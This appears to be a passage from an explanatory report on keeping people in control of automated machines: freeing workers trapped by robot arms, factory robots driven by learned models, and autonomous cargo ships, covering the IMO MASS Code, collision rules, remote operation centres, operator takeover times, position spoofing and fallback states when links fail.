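Rescuers need to move the arm, but the obvious methods are risky. Backing the robot out under power could crush the person further if someone chooses the wrong direction. Releasing the brakes by hand may let the arm drop. Under one manual for an Omron Techman robot, staff release the emergency switch, which restores power to the robot, wait ten seconds, and then hold down a button that frees the joints. That delay is dangerous for someone who can't breathe, and a colleague who has never practised may need much longer. ISO has separate clauses on preventing trapping and on moving a robot without drive power.

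Stopping a robot can also make it drop its load. A suction gripper may lose its hold when the power to its pump fails, and a part held 1.2 metres up reaches the floor in half a second. A spring-closed gripper holds the part without power, but it also keeps a trapped finger held. No single fallback state suits every job, so designers have to choose between these dangers for each one.

### Robots with general-purpose learned models

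A conventional assembly robot repeats a program that engineers wrote for one product. A robot driven by a general-purpose learned model can take an instruction such as "put the bearing in the housing" and work out the movements from camera images. Factories have begun to use such robots. Figure, a Californian company, has used humanoid robots to load sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina.

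The model takes over much of the strategy as well as the execution, but people still have to specify which part goes where, how accurately, how quickly, and what counts as a failure. They also have to step in when the robot fails. At 20 seconds per part, a robot handles 1,440 parts in an eight-hour shift. With a 99% success rate, it fails about 14 times a shift, or once every 33 minutes. If each failure takes a person two minutes to fix, one person can look after at most about 17 robots, according to the basic fan-out formula.

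The failures also matter for safety. If a person has to enter the cell after each failure, 14 failures create 14 chances to skip the lockout. At a 99.9% success rate, there would be one or two such chances. A factory trial should report how many times people entered the cell, as well as how many parts the robot placed. It should also count remote corrections, because a robot that seems to recover by itself may have had help.

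ISO's approach ties the safety assessment to a particular application, which makes it hard to apply to learned models. If a worker can give the robot a new task in one sentence, it is unclear when that becomes a new application. A cautious factory operator could assess a fixed list of parts, tools and work areas, and let the model choose freely only within that list. Part 2 of the standard also doesn't cover the mobility hazards of an arm on a mobile platform. A two-legged robot may fall on someone if an emergency stop cuts its power.

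An ordinary safety controller can limit a robot's speed and enforce a minimum distance from people, whatever the learned model commands. Contact is harder to make safe this way, because a force that is harmless from a blunt gripper can injure someone if the robot is holding a screwdriver point first. A person therefore still has to decide which tools the robot may pick up near people.

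## Autonomous ships

A loaded cargo ship may need half an hour and several miles to stop, while an assembly robot can stop in a fraction of a second. Events at sea also unfold more slowly, so people often have minutes or hours to change a plan. That time is useful only if somebody is paying attention, and on an automated ship that person may be in an office on land, monitoring other ships as well.

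### Voyage plan, collision avoidance and steering

The Japanese container ship *Genbu* has carried cargo regularly between Kobe and Tokyo since 30 January 2026. It is 134.9 metres long and holds about 700 standard containers, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026). The foundation, which leads the project, rates the ship as equivalent to Level 4 on SAE's scale for cars because it can navigate by itself in designated waters under certain conditions.

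| Layer | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Voyage plan (objective and strategy) | Reach Tokyo by 06:00 and stay 2 miles off the coast | The captain, perhaps with software proposing the route |
| Collision avoidance (strategy) | Turn to pass behind a ferry | Software, within limits that people set |
| Steering (execution) | Hold the new heading against the wind | Software |

Autopilots have held ships on course for about a century, but automated collision avoidance is newer. In one trial, the container ship *Suzaku* made 107 avoidance manoeuvres on its outbound voyage, Marine Link reports. A person who had to approve each one would have had little time for other work.

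How closely people supervise can change during a voyage. The DFFAS+ Consortium (2022), the group of companies behind *Genbu*, planned five modes:

- The ship navigates with no human involvement.
- The ship navigates while a person checks from time to time that the system is working.
- The system acts after a person approves.
- The ship follows a set track while a person watches the surroundings constantly.
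- A person steers.

The crew can switch to a less automated mode when traffic or weather gets worse. The consortium expected cars to reach Level 4 through technology alone, but ships to reach it through technology combined with the way people operate them.

*Genbu* still has people aboard, although some announcements describe the project's voyages as crewless. The Nippon Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026) shows a crew member watching the screens on its bridge at night. The foundation attributes roughly 80% of maritime accidents to human error, but automation wouldn't necessarily prevent that many. People ashore make mistakes too, and accident statistics leave out the accidents that crews prevented.

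### Decisions for the master

The *master*, or captain, is responsible for the ship. Many of the master's decisions change the objective or a constraint, and software can then work out the details.

Arrival time is a simple case. A voyage of 1,200 nautical miles takes 80 hours at 15 knots (nautical miles per hour) and 100 hours at 12. Fuel use per mile rises roughly with the square of the speed, so the faster voyage burns about 56% more. If the port has no free berth until hour 100, there is no point in hurrying. If a hospital is waiting for the cargo, the extra fuel may be worth buying.

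A ship's master choosing a route may have to weigh time against risk. Going through a narrow channel instead of round an island might save 30 nautical miles, or two and a half hours at 12 knots, but make running aground more likely.

Masters have a legal duty to help people in danger at sea. When a distress call comes in, software can calculate that a ship 24 nautical miles away would arrive in two hours at 12 knots, but the master must judge whether the ship could help once it arrived. Helping is harder if the ship has no crew.

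The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (MASS Code) in May 2026. The Code calls for a rescue plan specific to each ship, rescue equipment that works safely without a crew, and a way for people who get aboard to talk to the staff ashore. It doesn't explain how an uncrewed ship would lift an unconscious person out of the water.

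The decision to enter dangerous waters depends most on information that the ship can't measure. In 2026, during the war on Iran, ships and seafarers were stuck in the Persian Gulf behind the Strait of Hormuz. *New international framework will regulate ships* (IMO, 2026) reports that the IMO's safety committee asked governments in May to support their evacuation, send supplies and encourage crew changes.

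The strait is the only way in or out by sea, so a ship bound for a port inside the Gulf can't sail round the danger. It can go in, wait, or unload at a port outside the strait, such as Fujairah, and send the cargo on by road. Suppose that unloading outside costs an extra €100,000. A ship trapped inside would lose €30,000 a day for 60 days, and the company puts the chance of this at 2%:

> Expected cost of going in: 0.02 × 60 × €30,000 = €36,000

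Software that compares only these figures will send the ship in. It would choose the other port if the chance of getting trapped were above about 5.6%, but no one can tell from past voyages whether the chance in a new war is 2% or 20%. The calculation also leaves out the crew, who could spend those 60 days in a war zone.

An owner might accept more risk with an uncrewed ship, but a burning tanker would still endanger the crews of nearby ships and pollute the coast. A master who works ashore doesn't share the ship's danger and so could find it easier to agree to a risky voyage.

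### Half a mile or a mile

Suppose an automated ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship, 4 nautical miles to the east and 3 to the north, is heading west at the same speed. After t hours, the gaps between them in miles are:

> East–west: 4 − 12t
>
> North–south: 3 − 12t

The north–south gap closes after 15 minutes and the east–west gap after 20. The ships are closest halfway between those times, at 17.5 minutes, when each gap is half a mile:

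> Passing distance: √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 miles

Whether this is acceptable depends on the master's *standing orders*, the instructions that officers follow when the master is off the bridge. The northbound ship can carry on if the orders set a minimum passing distance of 0.5 miles, but it has to act if they set 1 mile. Even software that calculates the passing distance perfectly has to be given the minimum.

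If the ship does act, a small change of course or speed can be worse than none:

| What the northbound ship does immediately | Passing distance |
|---|---|
| Keeps its course and speed | 0.71 miles, ahead of the other ship |
| Turns 16° to the right | Almost zero |
| Slows to 9 knots | Zero |
| Turns 40° to the right | 1.03 miles, behind the other ship |

The small turn and the small reduction in speed each bring the northbound ship to the crossing point at the same time as the other ship. The 40° turn adds only about six minutes if the ship later returns to its track at the same angle.

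A master might require a margin of 2 miles in the open ocean but accept half a mile in a crowded strait, where a wider margin could rule out every available path. A narrow margin leaves less room for measurement errors. If the westbound ship is actually doing 13 knots, the passing distance falls from 0.71 to 0.51 miles.

A master ashore would need the software to report these figures clearly. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* trains naval-style reporting of this kind, and

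 this 2026 training system has students tell a captain who is away from the bridge which ship poses a risk, how close it will come and when, and what they recommend.

### The crossing rule and the duty to depart from it

The international collision regulations (COLREGs) assign a role to each ship in an encounter. When two powered ships are crossing and might collide, the ship that has the other on its right must give way and, if possible, avoid crossing ahead of it. In the example, the northbound ship must give way. It has to change course noticeably, while the other ship keeps its course and speed, as *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) explains.

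These duties apply only if there is a risk of collision, which the regulations don't define as a number of miles. If the northbound ship's software uses a limit of 0.5 miles, it won't turn the ship. An officer on the westbound ship who uses a 1-mile limit will think the northbound ship is failing to give way. Both limits may be reasonable, but the mismatch could lead the officer to make an unexpected manoeuvre.

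The regulations also require judgement about when to depart from them. Rule 2 requires seafarers to take account of special circumstances that may make a departure necessary "to avoid immediate danger". Under Rule 17, a ship that would normally keep its course must manoeuvre if the other ship doesn't do enough to prevent a collision.

The ordinary rules can contradict each other when a third ship is involved. A northbound ship that should turn out of the way of a westbound one, for example, should also hold its course if a third ship is overtaking it. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) points out that the regulations cover only pairs of ships, and presents a method that extends them to any number. Its case study uses only the rules for good visibility.

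Putting collision avoidance above the other rules is fairly easy to write into software, but deciding when a manoeuvre is early enough is harder. In the falsification paper's version of the rules, the ship must manoeuvre within a fixed time and remove the danger within twice that time. In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), a simulated container ship followed the rules 95% of the time and a tanker 85%, but allowing 15 more seconds for the manoeuvre raised the tanker's figure to 92%. The collisions that did occur happened when the other vessel didn't follow the rules, which is when Rules 2 and 17 matter most.

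*Staying on Spec* (2026) uses formal versions of the rules to monitor a ship's compliance in real time. Such a monitor can catch a ship that fails to give way, but it can also raise an alarm when a ship breaks a rule for a good reason that nobody described in advance.

Software also has to recognise the special circumstances. A flag may mean that divers are in the water, and ships should stay further from a burning boat than they would from other boats of its size. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) used AI models that interpret images and text to handle such scenes. The software draws several short paths across open water on the camera image, and the model picks a cautious one or holds the ship's position. An operator can take over immediately with a joystick.

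In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds were almost as good at scene understanding as slower ones. The system kept farther from fires than simple, purely geometric rules did. Newer models would probably do better. However, the tests used one camera-guided vessel and short manoeuvres, so they don't show that software could exercise a master's judgement over a whole voyage.

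### What the MASS Code requires

The MASS Code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026, and governments can choose whether to apply it. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032. Until then, the Code's provisions for ships and companies are worded with "should".

IMO uses "operational design domain" for the limits of each automated system and *operational envelope* for the capabilities and limits of the whole ship. The envelope covers the area, traffic, weather, communications and division of work between people and machines. A ship in trouble might go through these stages:

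1. Fog blinds the cameras, but the radar works well enough for the ship to continue safely at a lower speed. The cameras are outside their domain and the ship is inside its envelope, so it is in a *degraded state*.
2. The radar fails too. The ship can no longer stay within its envelope and enters a predefined fallback state, such as lying at anchor.
3. The anchor doesn't hold. The fallback has failed, and the company activates a *contingency plan*, such as sending a tug.

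The company must test the steps for entering and leaving a fallback state, and the ship must notify its operators when it enters one. Depending on the risks, the ship may need more than one independent fallback. These requirements are more demanding than a rule that a machine should stop when unsure, because the company must show that the fallback itself is safe.

The Code also asks companies to state, for each mode of operation, which functions are automated or remote, who or what performs and supervises them, and when the mode may change. Some shipping companies are planning limited autonomy. Marine Link's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a plan for a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be empty only in low-risk conditions, such as the open ocean.

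Software may not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. It can avoid other ships by itself, but should stay within preset limits around the planned route and alert the master if conditions require it to deviate from the plan. These limits should be set as carefully as the passing distance. In the crossing example, the 40° turn takes the ship about 1.7 miles off its track by the time the two ships are closest. If the plan allows only 1 mile, the safest manoeuvre exceeds that limit.

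Section 8.7 of the Code covers human oversight. Operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise the system, verify its decisions where appropriate, and intervene. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls.

To verify a decision, an operator needs to know why the software made it. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) tests explanations that contrast the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative. In the crossing example, the software could explain that it turned 40° because a 16° turn would have caused a collision. Only four experienced mariners gave feedback, in simulations that assumed perfect knowledge of the other ships' positions.

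Under the Code, every ship must have one human master at a time, who may work ashore. If anyone is aboard, the master should be aboard too, so companies can't move the master ashore and leave a small crew on the ship.

### One shore centre, several ships

A *remote operations centre* is a place ashore from which people can run some or all of a ship's functions. Massterly, a Norwegian company, has expanded its centre in steps. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that in July 2025 Massterly received approval to operate one ship from shore, and in October two per operator. In February 2026 it began a trial with three: the container ship *Yara Birkeland* and the cargo ships *Marit* and *Therese*.

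The Norwegian research institute SINTEF reports in *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* that *Marit*, built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, had two people aboard while it awaited final approval. Three ships were sailing without a chief engineer because one engineer ashore oversaw them all, but they still had bridge teams. The partners next want to move the navigator ashore, then the captain.

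So far, the Norwegian experience provides more evidence about supervising engines from shore than about one person navigating three ships. Starting with engine supervision is sensible because many engine faults develop slowly, while failing to notice another ship can lead to a collision within minutes.

Japan has two shore centres, one of them in a trailer that staff can tow away from a disaster. The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) reports that the project tested support for several autonomous ships at once. All four of the project's ships have passed government inspection.

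Section 6.4.2 of the MASS Code states that if a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the original approval may need review. An operator with two ships may have to choose between them when both need attention. Suppose, for illustration, that each ship needs an operator's full attention 5% of the time, at random. Two ships would both need it at once for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or 3.6 minutes a day. With three ships, at least two would need it at once for about ten minutes a day.

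The real figure could be much higher, because ships in the same area meet the same fog and may use the same satellite link. IMO partly allows for this. Under its Code, abnormal situations that affect several ships should trigger an alarm, and operators should be able to pass one ship's alerts to another workstation. The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator, so each government has to judge staffing for itself.

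SINTEF describes a similar arrangement, in which another shore crew takes over if several ships have problems at once. This works if the second crew is available and has enough time to understand the situation. A crew that takes over a ship two minutes before a collision is unlikely to have enough time.

### Whether operators can always be ready

Under section 8.7.2 of the IMO Code, the people responsible for a ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" its automated functions, without risk to the outcome of the task. If Bainbridge was right that people can stay vigilant for only half an hour, they cannot meet this requirement literally.

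The best test with ships is in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024). In it, 32 gamers and trained navigators supervised either one or three simulated ships. After watching for five or 30 minutes, they had either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. Each participant handled one event that the system detected and another that they had to notice themselves.

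People did worse with three ships, with less time, and without decision-support software. Neither the gamers nor the navigators did better overall. The length of the watch affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. This is encouraging, but 30 minutes is far shorter than a normal working shift, and participants in an experiment expect something to happen.

*Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* reports an older and smaller test in which six people monitored simulated cargo ships from shore. The paper concludes that the limits of human perception could cause problems even when the equipment was reliable.

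Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which takeovers on automated inland vessels could take more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. They also cite a survey that put the time for merchant ships at several minutes, including the walk to the controls. They knew of no published demonstration that one operator could reliably supervise several ships in realistic conditions.

A few minutes may be enough in open water. The table shows how far the northbound ship in the crossing example must turn to pass at least 1 mile behind the other one, assuming that it turns instantly:

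| Delay before turning | Turn needed |
|---|---|
| None | 40° |
| 5 minutes | 55° |
| 10 minutes | 90° |

An operator who needs five minutes to prepare still has a good option, but one who needs ten must turn the ship at right angles to its route, possibly towards shallow water or other traffic. In a harbour, even five minutes is too long, because the whole encounter may last two.

The Code's next requirements are more realistic. Operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take control. Only the ship can provide that time, by requesting a takeover early or entering a safe fallback state. A regulator should therefore require the company to demonstrate that operators are constantly ready, using surprise takeovers late in a quiet shift while they supervise the full number of ships. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive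 Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) similarly recommends certifying operators on demonstrated competence instead of course attendance alone, using simulations with faulty sensors, delayed communications and several ships.

### False positions, lost links and ships that can't stop

A good plan can also fail if the software has the wrong position for another ship. Ships broadcast their positions through a system called AIS. Suppose the westbound ship's broadcast puts it 3 miles north of the automated ship when it is 4 miles north. The software calculates that the ships will pass 0.71 miles apart, but they will collide in 20 minutes. Radar would reveal the error because it measures the distance directly.

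An attacker can also send false satellite signals that make a ship miscalculate its position. A sudden jump of a mile is easy to detect, but a false position that drifts by 10 metres a minute will be 600 metres out after an hour. Checked against only the ship's speed and compass, the drift would look like a current of about a third of a knot. Comparing the position with radar echoes from the coast or with the water depth would be a better check. An operator ashore who sees only the calculated position will see the same false position.

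The IMO has approved a successor to AIS that can authenticate messages, with new regulations expected in January 2028. Authentication should make it harder to impersonate a ship, but it can't correct a false position that a genuine ship broadcasts by mistake.

If the connection to shore fails, nobody on shore can correct the ship. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied remote navigation on inland waterways and considered a total loss of connection a critical risk. It concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as software that can hold a safe position or track. The MASS Code calls for connections that survive a single failure, and for a fallback state when necessary.

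Emergencies may also happen together. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) simulates a river ferry with a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and a lost connection. The current MASS Code wouldn't cover that ferry because it applies only to cargo ships.

Stopping is a poor general response to a lost link. If the northbound ship in the crossing example lost its link at the start, shut off its engine and slowed evenly to a stop over 30 minutes, it would cover another 3 miles and pass about 0.32 miles from the westbound ship, less than half the gap it would have left by carrying on. It would also come to rest across the path of other traffic.

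A stopped ship still moves with the wind and current. An anchor can hold it in shallow water, but not in the deep ocean, and many cargo ships can't hold a position with their engines in strong wind. The best fallback may be to continue to a quiet area, if the ship can still steer and detect other vessels.

If the engine fails, the ship may have no good fallback of its own. Suppose it is 6 miles from rocks and drifting towards them at 2 knots, which leaves three hours. A tug 40 miles away that travels at 12 knots needs three hours and 20 minutes. The company would have to keep a tug closer or plan a route farther from the coast, and the master has to make that choice before the ship sails.
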